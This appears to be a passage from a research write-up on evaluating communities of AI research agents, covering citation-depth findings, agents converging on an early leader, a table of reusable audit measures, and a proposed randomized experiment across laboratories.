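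These comparisons are between agents and people, so they can't separate the effect of the community from the abilities of its individual agents. Two other findings are more direct evidence of what the agents gained from each other. Chains of citations between agent studies were no deeper than a random baseline would predict, so there is little sign that the agents built long lines of work on earlier results. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring, which fits the narrowing that Wen and colleagues saw in their undirected team. But crowding is harmful only if it lowers the final result, and on some tasks the early leader may be worth pursuing.

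### Measures worth reusing

A testbed could adopt several of these methods without building a whole society:

| Measure | How to use it in a test of groups | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger of numbers | Recompute a random sample from the saved files | The entry must also name the metric, condition and run |
| Flawed and corrected drafts | Subtract the reviewer's false-alarm rate from its detection rate | The corrected version should admit its remaining limits |
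| Criticisms as scripts | Count how many objections change the conclusion | The script may itself be wrong |
| Scrambled text | Discard any judge that rates it as highly as the original | Passing is a minimum, not proof of good judgment |
| New concepts | Have people classify papers without knowing who wrote them | Both sides need the same selection |
| Hidden and visible scores | Run the same team both ways and compare final results | Variety alone is not success |

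The text-only referees score 11/16 − 10/16, or about 0.06, on the second measure. A perfect reviewer would score 1, and a coin toss would score 0. The measure takes little work to run because the tester only has to plant known flaws and then repair them.

The ledger makes it feasible to audit even a very large group, because the sample needed doesn't grow with the number of results. If a tester recomputes 300 randomly chosen numbers and finds no errors, the true error rate is very probably below 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n, where n is the sample size). A 1% error rate in 1.92 million numbers would still mean about 19,000 errors, so the tester should also check every number behind a headline claim.

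A community of 35 laboratories is also large enough for a controlled experiment. A tester could randomly connect 17 of them to a shared server and leave the other 18 isolated, with the same models, budgets and problems. The unit of comparison would be the laboratory, not the agent. By the usual rule of thumb, 17 on each side is enough to detect a difference of about one standard deviation between laboratories. The experiment would miss a modest benefit from communication, but it would measure the effect of the connections directly, which is impossible in a single connected community, however many agents it has.
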